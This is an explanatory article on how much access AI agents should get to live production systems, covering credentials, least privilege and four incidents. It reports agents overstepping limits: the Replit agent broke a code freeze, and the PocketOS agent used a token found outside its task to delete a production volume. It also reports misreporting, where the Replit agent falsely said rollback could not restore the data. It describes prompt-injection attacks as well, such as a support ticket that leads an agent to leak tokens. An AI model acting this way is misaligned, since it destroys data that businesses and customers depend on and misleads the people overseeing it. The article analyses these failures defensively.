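# Keeping AI agents out of production systems, or limiting them with access controls

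## Production systems, credentials and AI agents

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and takes a series of actions through tools to reach a goal. Companies first used language models mostly to write text for people to read. They now also let agents run commands, change databases and restart servers, sometimes on the live systems that serve their customers. Some agents have deleted data that a business needed, as one did at the software company PocketOS, and others have taken services down.

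Engineers and security specialists disagree about how much access AI agents should have to production systems. Some would keep agents out altogether. Others regard an agent as one more holder of powerful credentials, like an administrator or a deployment script, and would limit it with the kinds of permissions companies have used for decades. A third group would decide action by action, letting the agent do whatever someone can easily undo and requiring approval for everything else.

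### Live systems and their copies

A production system is the live system that real users and data depend on. For an online shop, it consists of the website that customers see, the database of their orders, and the servers and storage they run on. A staging environment is a copy of the live system that engineers use for testing, where a mistake should harm nobody. An engineer who deletes the orders table in staging can rebuild it in an afternoon, but the same command in production erases orders that customers have paid for. A single name in a configuration file may determine which system the command runs on.

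Many changes to production are easy to reverse, such as an update to a web page, but deleting data can be permanent. Cloud providers rent out computers and storage, and they sell much of that storage as volumes, which are virtual disks that customers attach to rented machines. Once a customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS) deletes a volume, its data is gone and the volume can't be attached to any machine, according to AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume*. A customer who took a snapshot beforehand can create a new volume from it, but the new volume won't include anything written after the snapshot.

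Some providers offer soft delete, which lets the customer undo a deletion for a set time before the provider erases the data. AWS's version, Recycle Bin, did not cover volumes until November 2025 (*Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes*, 2025). AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin* warns that a resource is permanently deleted if it matches no retention rule at the time, so customers can recover it only if they set up a rule beforehand.

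Backups don't cover everything either, because other people use a live system. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, highlighted a case that ABC News reported in August 2026. An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system without approval, to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not reverse the removal. A customer removed this way may miss the class before anyone corrects the record.

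### One request, from credential to deletion

Suppose a company runs a program that deletes unused storage volumes. This is ordinary automation, because an engineer wrote its steps in advance. To delete a volume, the program sends AWS a request. The sample request in AWS's *DeleteVolume* documentation is a single web address containing the name of the action, the volume's identifier and some authentication parameters.

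Those parameters come from a credential, which is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of who is asking and that determines what the holder may do. A token is a string of characters that a program sends with its request. The system cannot tell whether the sender is the token's rightful holder. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, notes that attackers can steal tokens when organisations never change them, share them among several agents or store them carelessly.

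When the request arrives, AWS first authenticates it by checking which identity the credential belongs to, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*. The identity may be a person's account. For a program, it is often a service account, which belongs to the program rather than to a person (security staff also call this a "non-human identity"). It may also be a role, a named set of permissions that a person or program takes on temporarily. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, an application that authenticates as a service account can reach every resource that the account has permission to reach.

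AWS then checks permissions by gathering the details of the request and looking up the policies that apply. A policy is a written rule about what an identity may do to a resource. AWS denies a request unless a policy explicitly allows it, and an explicit denial overrides any permission (AWS, 2025). A company can use this to layer limits. If the clean-up program's own policy lets it delete any volume, but an organisation-wide policy forbids deleting volumes, AWS refuses the request. The only exception to this default of denial is the root user, the account's master identity, which has full access.

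If the program has permission and no machine is using the volume, AWS deletes it and replies with a request number and the word "true". A programmer can first add a setting called DryRun to check the permission without deleting anything.

A person who deletes a volume through AWS's website must first type "delete" into a box, but a program's request needs no such confirmation. AWS checks the requester's identity and whether that identity may delete the volume. It doesn't check whether the deletion is a good idea, or whether an engineer, a script or a language model wrote the request.

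### Least privilege and blast radius

If the permission check is the last safeguard between a mistaken request and the data, the data's safety depends heavily on how broad the permissions are. Security engineers still use the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It says that each user or program should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". In their airline example, a reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings, but only the staff handling a flight's boarding may also print its passenger list.

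Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the principle of least privilege primarily limits the damage from an accident or error.

Engineers now use the term "blast radius" for the most damage that one mistaken or hijacked action can do with the permissions it has. Suppose a bug makes the clean-up program pick the wrong volume. If its service account can delete only staging volumes labelled as temporary, the bug does little damage. If the account can delete every volume the company owns, the same bug can destroy the orders database. Better code makes such accidents rarer but doesn't reduce the blast radius, which depends only on the permissions.

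Companies give AI agents more access than they need because narrow permissions are tedious to work out and broad ones don't block the agent's work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, not just those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. They also describe a hypothetical company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews those permissions only once, on the day the agent starts work.

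### The agent loop

An agent sends the same kinds of request as the clean-up program but produces them differently. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes AI models that act on a user's behalf by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. A tool here is anything the surrounding software can operate for the model, such as a web browser, a command line or a cloud provider's request interface.

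The loop starts with a goal in ordinary language, such as "cut our storage bill". The surrounding software passes the goal to the language model with a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, which is text that names a tool and fills in its settings. The software, not the model, carries out the call, using whatever credential it has, and adds the result to the model's next input. The model then produces the next call, and so on until it reports that the job is finished or someone stops it.

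In the storage bill example, the agent's first call might list the company's volumes, and the second might find which ones no machine is using. The third could be the deletion request described above. The model writes that request only a moment before the software executes it, whereas an engineer could have read the clean-up program's deletion step before running it.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an AI agent than to a phone app. As Christodorescu and colleagues point out, an app's developer knows what the app is for and can choose its permissions in advance, while an agent gets its purpose from the user's instructions, and the next instruction may change it. Their example is the instruction "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a site where software teams keep their code and task lists). The agent needs to open that one page and write in its comment box. It should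 have no access to anything else in GitLab or to the rest of the user's browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs a different set of permissions. Several groups are building permission systems for agents to deal with this problem.

### How agents come by their permissions

An AI agent usually inherits the permissions of the person who runs it. A coding agent on a developer's laptop typically runs under the developer's own account, so it can open any file the developer can, including those containing cloud keys. A browser agent works inside whatever sites its user has logged in to. Stanfield IT, an IT services firm, writes on its blog that agents get all of the account's permissions, rather than only those the task needs. A company blog is a weak source, but the claim follows from how credentials work. Google Cloud describes the same behavior for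 any program that authenticates as a service account.

The developer needs permissions for a whole job and knows which database is which, but the agent receives all of those permissions for a task that may take five minutes. The cloud provider's log also records all of the agent's actions under the developer's name. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies therefore recommends that developers build each agent with its own identity and keys, and it lists unintended inheritance of roles among the ways agents end up with too much access.

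An agent with more permissions than its users can become what security engineers call a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer permissions uses to do what they could not do directly. In the agencies' example, a company lets an agent install software updates and gives it write access across the file system. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions cover both.

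Someone who isn't a user of the agent can still give it orders through prompt injection. The attacker plants text in material the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, an email could get a mail-sorting agent to download malware without the attacker ever holding the agent's credential.

### How much access to give

Between an agent that cannot reach production and one that can do anything there, a company has several places to stop.

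| Level of access | Example | What the agent's own credential allows in production |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No connection | A coding agent works on a sealed-off test machine | Nothing |
| 2. A copy of the data | An agent looks for billing errors in last night's copy of the orders database | Nothing |
| 3. Read-only access to the live system | During an outage, an agent reads the live error logs and suggests a cause | Reading |
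| 4. Proposing changes that a person or pipeline applies | An agent writes a fix, and an engineer reads it and releases it | Nothing, or reading |
| 5. Changes behind an approval gate | An agent asks to delete a volume, and the request waits for an engineer's approval | Writing, once someone approves |
| 6. Scoped changes without approval | An agent restarts one particular service whenever it stops responding | Writing, within a fixed scope |
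| 7. Everything a human operator can do | An agent works in an administrator's session | Everything the administrator's does |

Keeping agents out of production can mean either of two policies. Full exclusion (level 1) gives an agent no credential and no network path that reaches production. Write exclusion (levels 2 and 3) lets an agent read production, or a copy of it, but never change it. The policies protect against different kinds of security violation, which Saltzer and Schroeder sorted into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use. Write exclusion deals with modification but does much less about release, since last night's copy of the orders database contains the same names and addresses as the live one.

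Level 4 is harder to classify because the agent holds no credential that can change production, yet its work ends up there. If an engineer reads each change properly before releasing it, write exclusion still limits what the agent can do to production. If a deployment pipeline (a program that tests new code and installs it on the live system) applies whatever the agent submits, the agent is in effect changing production with the pipeline's credential.

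At level 5 the agent holds a credential that allows writes, and the protection comes from an approval gate, which holds an action until a person or a separate check allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder described an early form of this idea, the "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which makes room for human judgment about whether the access is necessary. They also favoured locks that take two keys held by different parties, so that no single accident or deception is enough to open them.

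Most of the dispute is about how far up this scale to go, and whether the limit should be the same for every kind of action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise never giving agents broad or unrestricted access, and using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They recommend starting with little access, adding more in phases, and reducing it when something fails. Beyond ruling out broad access, they do not set a single limit for everyone.

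A company that stops at level 1 still needs access controls. An access control is a rule, enforced by the system itself, about which identity may do what to which resource, and "this agent may do nothing to production" is such a rule. Saltzer and Schroeder counted complete isolation as a protection system like the others. Their simplest example, a computer that completely isolates its users from one another, still needs hardware to check every reference to memory and further safeguards to stop users from tampering with that hardware's settings. A company enforces isolation on an agent by setting firewall rules, using separate accounts and keeping production keys out of any place the agent can read. Telling the agent in its instructions to leave production alone does not enforce it. If a developer once saved a production token in a project folder and forgot about it, an agent that can open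 that folder and reach the internet has access to production, even if company policy forbids it.

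## Production failures involving AI agents

Between July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents deleted production data or interrupted a live service in four cases with fairly detailed public accounts. Three small companies, SaaStr, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, published their own accounts. Public information about the fourth case, at Amazon, comes from employees who spoke anonymously to a newspaper and from the company's reply.

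Many accounts of these failures also rely on the agents' own explanations. When someone asks an agent why it deleted a database, the language model produces a plausible answer from the conversation so far. That answer may be correct, but it is weaker evidence than a log of the agent's actions.

### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Replit is a website where people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, a practice its users call vibe coding. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, began using the agent in July 2025 to build an app for that community. By 17 July he was calling Replit the most addictive app he had ever used, as The Register reported in *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025).

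The agent could write to the database that held the app's live records. At the time, Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and live use, which SaaStr admits its team never imagined. Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and told the agent to make no more changes without permission. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so Lemkin's existed only as text in the conversation.

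On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the whole database. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's account, in which it saw database queries coming back empty, "panicked" and ran the command npm run db:push. Programmers commonly use a command of that name to make a database's structure match the one in their code, and it can wipe tables. But if the queries were already coming back empty, something may have emptied the database before the agent ran that command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data, but didn't say how. He promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV.

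The lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, Tom's Hardware reported in *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. The agent's apology included the phrase "months of work", which 80 Level repeated as fact. Lemkin had first tried Replit only that month, so the app can't have been months old, although some of the data may have been. SaaStr says it was still building the app and mentions no customers who lost service.

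The agent told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore a database and that every earlier version was gone. He tried the rollback anyway, and by 19 July he had his data back. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that he would have challenged the agent's claim about the deletion if he had known what he has since learned about AI.

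Replit responded by giving each app separate development and production databases and restricting the agent to the development one by default. According to Replit's documentation, the two now run on different infrastructure. The company also began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

Nobody disputes that the agent deleted the data, but the accounts differ over the warnings it received. SaaStr writes that the agent broke the freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The Register quotes Lemkin on the eleven warnings just after describing a different problem, a database of 4,000 people the agent had invented. Either way, repeating the instruction didn't work. On 20 July Lemkin tried another freeze, and the agent broke it within seconds of his posting that such freezes were unenforceable.

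### Kiro and AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times first reported this in February 2026 in *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, citing four people familiar with the matter. The exact task is not public, but a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an agent resolve an issue without intervening.

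Employees said AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. Such a change would normally need a second person's approval, but the engineers involved didn't require it. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting by default, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon publicly blamed a misconfigured role, which explains why AWS's permission check allowed the change, but not whether someone approved Kiro's plan or had switched off the authorisation requests.

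According to the Financial Times's sources, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Engineers routinely do this with staging systems because rebuilding is often quicker than repairing. Deleting a live environment leaves customers without service until the new one works.

The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon says it affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. The Financial Times said it affected parts of mainland China and was far less severe than a 15-hour AWS outage two months earlier. Neither account mentions lost data or explains how engineers restored the service. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access and gave staff more training.

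Amazon disputes the cause, arguing that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also disputes the number of incidents. Employees told the Financial Times about an earlier disruption, which three of them linked to a different Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that this disruption had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", then publicly called the claim that a second event "impacted AWS" entirely false. Both statements can be true if the earlier disruption affected only an internal system.

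A spokesperson confirmed the December interruption to Reuters. Reuters dated both alleged outages to December, while the Financial Times had placed them only in recent months. GeekWire noted that Amazon's rebuttal mostly repeated points already in the original article, and that Amazon sells these agents to its customers. The Financial Times reported that Amazon has an internal postmortem, but Amazon's public statement gives none of the step-by-step detail a postmortem would normally contain.

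### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering through free online courses. He described his failure in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a post in his newsletter, alexeyondata. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to help move a different website to AWS.

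He managed his AWS systems with Terraform, a program that reads a description of the desired servers and databases and sends the cloud provider requests to create them. Terraform records what it has built in a state file. Its "plan" command lists the changes it would make, "apply" makes them, and "destroy" deletes everything the state file lists.

Grigorev let the agent run all three commands and AWS's command-line tool on an account that also held the live course platform. The agent had advised him to keep the new website's setup separate from the platform's, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

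Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the account as empty and began building everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the command and told the agent to find and delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he fetched the old Terraform folder, including the state file, and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the two sets of resources.

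The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production systems. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then said it could not finish the job piece by piece and would run "terraform destroy" instead, because deleting the resources through the tool that created them would be cleaner. Grigorev thought this was logical and let it go ahead, still believing that Terraform was tracking only the duplicates. His timeline describes an "auto-approve" command, which skips Terraform's usual request to type "yes".

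The agent deleted the database, the network and the servers behind the course platform, along with two and a half years of students' homework, projects and rankings. One table held 1,943,200 rows. AWS's automatic snapshots disappeared too, because the deletion request covered them.

Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded to a faster AWS support plan, which added about 10% to his bill. Support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account, and AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. He had already been considering how to recover the active course's data without the snapshot, but the data for older courses would have been permanently lost.

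Grigorev turned on deletion protection, moved the state file to shared storage and made backups that Terraform doesn't control. Every day, a program now restores the previous night's backup and runs a query on it to check that it works. The agent no longer executes Terraform commands. Grigorev reads each plan and runs it himself.

Grigorev calls the incident his fault, so there is little dispute except over which mistake mattered most. Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small setup error on a new laptop. That error produced the duplicates, but production was still running after it. The deletion also required the agent to swap the state files and choose "destroy", and Grigorev to let it. He told the story again in *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, an interview on the site of Rootly, which sells incident-management software.

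### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using an agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the company's staging environment. Crane described what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS's systems. To do so, it searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.

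A single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it commands, deleted the volume in nine seconds. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API deleted the volume immediately, as Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether staging and production shared the volume. It also listed safety rules it had broken. Crane calls the reply a confession. One of those rules forbids destructive commands in git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume over the web isn't a git command, so the rule as quoted didn't cover it, although the deletion plainly went against the rule's purpose. The Verge's *PocketOS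 maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises caution about details from the chatbot itself.

PocketOS lost its production database and, as far as Crane could see, every recent backup. The next morning, a Saturday, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. He restored the system from a three-month-old backup, which lacked every reservation and new customer added since. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest.

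Railway later recovered the database, and according to Abdelwahab the customer has all its data back. Railway has since extended the 48-hour undo period to deletions made through the API.

Retellings of the case disagree on several points, which the two first-hand accounts mostly settle:

- **The date was Friday 24 April 2026.** Crane, writing on the Saturday, put the deletion on the previous afternoon, and he noted that it came a day after a Railway announcement of 23 April. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page gives the same date. Later dates, such as the 27 April on OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), follow the news coverage.
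- **The token had access to the whole account.** Crane wrote that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, limited to one workspace, project or environment, but that the process for creating a token hadn't made the choice obvious. Both can be partly right. The narrower tokens he describes limit where the holder can act, and he doesn't mention one that would allow changes to web addresses but forbid deleting volumes.
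- **The data came back, on Railway's account.** Crane's description of three missing months was accurate when he wrote it. Tom's Hardware and The Verge later reported the recovery, though the claim that it was complete comes from Railway, which has an interest in saying so.

The accounts also differ over the backups. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, says they were stored in the same volume as the data and were deleted with it. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. He doesn't say which copy the company used.

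### What each failure needed

Each case combined a permission, a missing check and a decision by the agent. The last column of the table is the least certain, because it depends partly on what the agents wrote about themselves and, for Kiro, on anonymous sources.

| Case | Permission | Missing check | Agent's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr | Write access to one database holding both test and live records | A freeze that the system enforced, not just an instruction | To run a database command during the freeze |
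| Kiro | An engineer's role, broader than Amazon intended | A second person's approval | To delete and recreate a live environment |
| DataTalks.Club | Terraform and AWS access to the account holding the course platform | Deletion protection, and a person reading the list of resources before "destroy" ran | To swap in the old state file, then to delete everything on it |
| PocketOS | A token for the whole Railway account, left in a file | A confirmation step or undo period for deletions through the API | To use a token from outside its task, then to delete a volume without checking what it held |

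People set up or overlooked every permission in the table. Lemkin and Crane didn't know that their agents could damage production. Lemkin thought testing happened in a separate database, and Crane had given his agent a staging task. A written ban on agents in production would probably not have stopped either deletion. A separate database would have prevented Lemkin's, and a narrower token, stored elsewhere, would have prevented Crane's.

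Grigorev's case is different because he saw the agent's plan before it ran. The agent's message named the command, and he knew Terraform well enough to teach it, but the message didn't show that the state file had changed. An approval gate that displayed only that message would have misled him in the same way. A list of the resources the command would delete would have included the production database.

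### What incident counts can and cannot show

A count of cases is much harder to interpret than a single well-documented case, which can show that a kind of failure is possible. When Crane reported the PocketOS deletion, Railway's chief executive replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". Individual cases can also show which safeguards were missing, and several of these companies changed their systems within days.

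Public databases are one source of incident counts, but their entries vary in quality. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. Its PocketOS entry reports significant data loss and the deletion of all backups but omits the later recovery. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) attributes at least two outages to unauthorised changes by Kiro. The Financial Times's sources, however, linked the earlier outage to Q Developer and said engineers had allowed Kiro to make its changes. Amazon denies that a second event affected AWS.

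The AI Incident Database groups press reports under numbered incidents. Its Kiro entry includes news articles, Amazon's rebuttal and a personal blog, so readers have to decide which to believe. Its Replit entry contains five reports of one deletion, so a tally of reports instead of incidents would count that deletion five times.

Lists of incidents leave out an unknown number of failures and nearly all the successes. Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all had audiences and chose to write about what went wrong. Crane ended his post by asking other Cursor and Railway customers with similar experiences to contact him. That is a good way to find more failures but not to learn how common they are, because customers whose agents worked without trouble had no reason to reply. Large companies have reasons to keep failures quiet, and the Kiro interruption became public two months later only because employees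 talked.

Vendors also collect and retell these stories. Four days after Lemkin's post about the deletion, CodeConductor's *Replit AI Wiped a Production Database* (2025) retold the case to promote CodeConductor's product as the alternative. A vendor may get every fact right and still choose cases that its product would have prevented. Crane's list of earlier Cursor failures has a similar problem, since he compiled it while in dispute with the company. One entry describes a user who lost a dissertation and an operating system on a personal computer, which is serious but not a production failure.

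Even people who have all the facts may disagree about which incidents to count. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes several outages of Amazon's shopping site in one week of March 2026, one of which lasted six hours. Internal documents linked a "trend of incidents" to changes that engineers had made with the help of generative AI. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that faulty AI-written code hadn't caused it. The total depends on whether to count only incidents in which an agent acts on production itself, or also those in which a person releases code it wrote or an engineer follows its bad advice.

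The largest gap in the evidence is the total number of tasks agents have done on production systems, including those that caused no damage. Four serious failures in 1,000 tasks would be a rate of one in 250, which most companies would find alarming, but in 10 million tasks the rate would be one in 2.5 million. Nobody has published a figure that would show which rate is closer to the real one. A rising number of failures wouldn't show that agents are becoming less reliable, because if companies give agents twice as many tasks, failures will double even if the agents are just as reliable as before.

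A fair comparison of AI agents with engineers and scripts would need the same figures for each, doing similar work with similar permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no numbers. It may be better placed than most companies to produce them, because it had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and, according to employees, was tracking their use closely.

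## The case for keeping agents out of production

People who would keep AI agents out of production don't need to know how often agents fail. Their argument is about what a company can guarantee before anything goes wrong. In its strongest form it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do.
2. The permissions an agent holds are always looser than the company intended.
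3. Some damage to a production system is permanent.
4. Therefore the only dependable limit is to give agents no access to production.

Loose permissions are riskier for an agent than for ordinary automation. A clean-up script may hold a credential that can delete every database a company owns, but if no step in the script deletes a database, the extra permission usually goes unused. An agent has no fixed steps, so it might use any permission it holds.

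The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies note that an agent can respond to identical prompts with different actions, partly because a model's output is somewhat random and partly because the data around it changes. An agent that behaves well in a test may therefore behave differently the next day. In one of their examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates because installing them requires a restart. An agent could do that without exceeding its permissions.

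The evidence doesn't support the word "always" in the claim about permissions, since the agencies write only that organisations "often" grant permissions too broadly. They also describe how a permission can become outdated. In a hypothetical case, a company adds another firm's scheduling component to its customer support agent without reviewing what the component can access. The system checks permissions only at start-up and then relies on the saved result. An attacker who takes over the component can therefore use account-management functions that should need a fresh check each time, and then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

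*The Need for Agentic Data Environments* (2026), from DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, contrasts the benefits of agents, which build up over time, with harms that are "abrupt, unexpected, and effectively unbounded today". A company that saves an hour a day with an agent for a year may still lose more than it gained if the agent then permanently deletes the customer database. DAPLab asks what guarantees the systems around an agent should provide, rather than concluding that agents should stay out. A system that could undo any deletion would remove much of this worry.

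The three premises don't quite establish the conclusion. If only some damage is permanent, a company could keep agents away from deletions and still let them restart a web server. Supporters of exclusion need to add that companies can't reliably tell which actions could do permanent damage. The gym assistant that took a customer off a waiting list is a small example, since nobody would have listed that as a dangerous operation.

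They can also argue that it is easier to check that an agent has no access than to check that it has the right access. An engineer can find out whether an agent holds a production key, but working out whether a few hundred permissions are safe in every combination is much harder. This is probably the strongest argument for keeping agents out, because it holds even if most companies set permissions fairly well.

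### A general argument against autonomy

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about all agents, not just those in production. The four researchers work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers to share. They rank systems on five levels by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, a program prints what the model writes. At the next three, the model chooses which part of the program runs, then which tools to use and with what settings, and then whether to take another step. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code.

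The researchers considered how giving a model more control affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and concluded that the risks to people rise with autonomy. They see a sharp change in security at the highest level of autonomy, where an agent writes and runs its own code and can open breaches that its developers never foresaw. At lower levels, developers control what code the agent can reach and can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders.

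A coding agent with a command line writes and runs code, which would put it at the top level of autonomy. But Mitchell and colleagues also define full autonomy as running self-written code "beyond predefined constraints", and an agent whose account cannot delete anything is working within a constraint. On that definition, access controls could make an unacceptable agent acceptable. The researchers favour "semi-autonomous" systems that leave people some control. Their paper supports the claim that nobody can list an agent's actions in advance, but it doesn't call for keeping agents out of live systems.

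The paper is also an analysis of research and product marketing, with no experiment or failure rates. The researchers find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, yet their summary lists efficiency and better assistance among the possible gains as autonomy increases. These claims are consistent only if an agent can deliver those gains without full autonomy.

### Who would exclude what

Some database companies recommend keeping agents out of production entirely, at least for their own agent tools. Supabase, which hosts databases, offers an MCP server, a program that lets agents work with its service through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Supabase tells customers never to connect the server to production data and says it is designed only for development and testing. Neon, another database host, advises connecting agents to a development branch, a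 separate version of the database for testing, with anonymised data if the work needs realistic records. Both companies want customers to use agents, which makes their warnings somewhat more credible, although warnings also help vendors avoid blame.

The case for barring agents even from reading production data rests mostly on prompt injection. Simon Willison (2025) described an attack on a Supabase database that holds both customer support messages and private access tokens. The attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for the agent. When a developer's agent reads the ticket, it may follow them and copy the tokens from their private table into the ticket, where the attacker can see them. Read-only access would stop the agent from posting the tokens, because that requires writing to the database. But if the agent can also send email or open web pages, it has other ways to get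 the data out. Nobody can recall leaked data, so the argument from permanent damage applies to reading as well as to deleting.

In *AI Agents in CI/CD* (the pipelines that test and release code), Grigor Khachatryan rejects blanket read-only access because production logs often contain password reset links and login tokens. He points out that even a token that expires after 15 minutes lasts long enough for someone to copy data out. He would give no cloud credentials to an agent reviewing code from an unknown contributor. An agent working on trusted code could see a narrow selection of live information, and changes to production would go through a separate path that requires approval. His position is in most cases stricter than only barring agents from making changes, but it stops short of keeping them out of production entirely.

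Other engineers argue that coding agents don't need access to production. According to travis.media's *How to Safely Use AI Coding Agents in a Real Codebase*, an agent can write a new feature without the address of the production database, a live payment key or an administrator's cloud credential. That is true of most programming, but the argument doesn't apply when a company wants an agent to repair a live system during an outage.

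Some people in security operations support denying AI agents write access to production systems. American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* covers a presentation by two practitioners, Gupta and Mittal, who said that analysts worked faster when a model summarised, drafted and linked evidence, but that the agent created new incidents when teams asked it to make decisions or act on security alerts.

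Engineers who have had bad experiences with agents don't always want to exclude them from production. Willison (2025) also quoted Steve Yegge, a software engineer who gave a coding agent access to his production systems on Google Cloud. It promptly wiped a production database password and locked his network. Yegge called it "dangerous and stupid" to run such agents with permission checks disabled, which is an argument for keeping the checks on. After the Replit deletion, Jason Lemkin wrote that AI agents "cannot be trusted, and that is by design" (quoted in Bytebase's *How to Prevent an AI Agent From Dropping Your Production Database*), a view compatible with either excluding agents or limiting their access.

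### Systems that control machinery

The official guidance that comes closest to denying agents write access covers operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as dams, wastewater plants and traffic signals. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) was published in December 2025 by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. It states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because they can produce plausible but false information.

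The agencies recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI system instead of giving that system a standing connection into the network. In one example, a program reads equipment data and recommends when to do maintenance, but cannot change anything. If the program is wrong or an attacker takes it over, it has no route back to the machinery, though staff could still act on bad advice.

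The agencies don't forbid AI from controlling equipment, but they tell operators to limit active control without a person involved, and to be cautious because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI updates control logic, they recommend safety thresholds and points at which a person can intervene. The guidance also covers older kinds of machine learning, which operators already use close to the equipment to detect faults. Operators mostly use language models in business offices, on exported data.

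### The Five Eyes guidance

Supporters of exclusion can point to the two limits in the introduction to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*: agents should not have broad access, "especially to sensitive data or critical systems", and should be used only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, issued the guidance jointly, and CISA announced it on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026).

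The ban on broad access still allows narrow access, even to a critical system. The limit to low-risk tasks restricts agents more. Few companies would call changing a live customer database low-risk, so a strict reading would keep agents away from most writes to production, though a looser one could allow an agent to restart a minor internal service.

The rest of the guidance is hard to reconcile with a strict reading that limits agents to low-risk tasks. The agencies recommend that a person approve before an agent resets a system, sends data out of the network or deletes critical records. They suggest that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. An organisation that used agents only for low-risk tasks would have little use for such rules. The agencies may intend the rules to guard against agents drifting beyond their assigned work,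 since they also want controls that stop an agent from moving into higher-risk activities on its own.

More than ten pages of the guidance cover security practices, many of them about identity and permissions. Among other things, the agencies recommend:

- credentials that expire when the job is finished, and temporary ones for high-impact actions
- a fresh proof of identity before every privileged request
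- a register of approved agents, with access denied to any agent or key not on it
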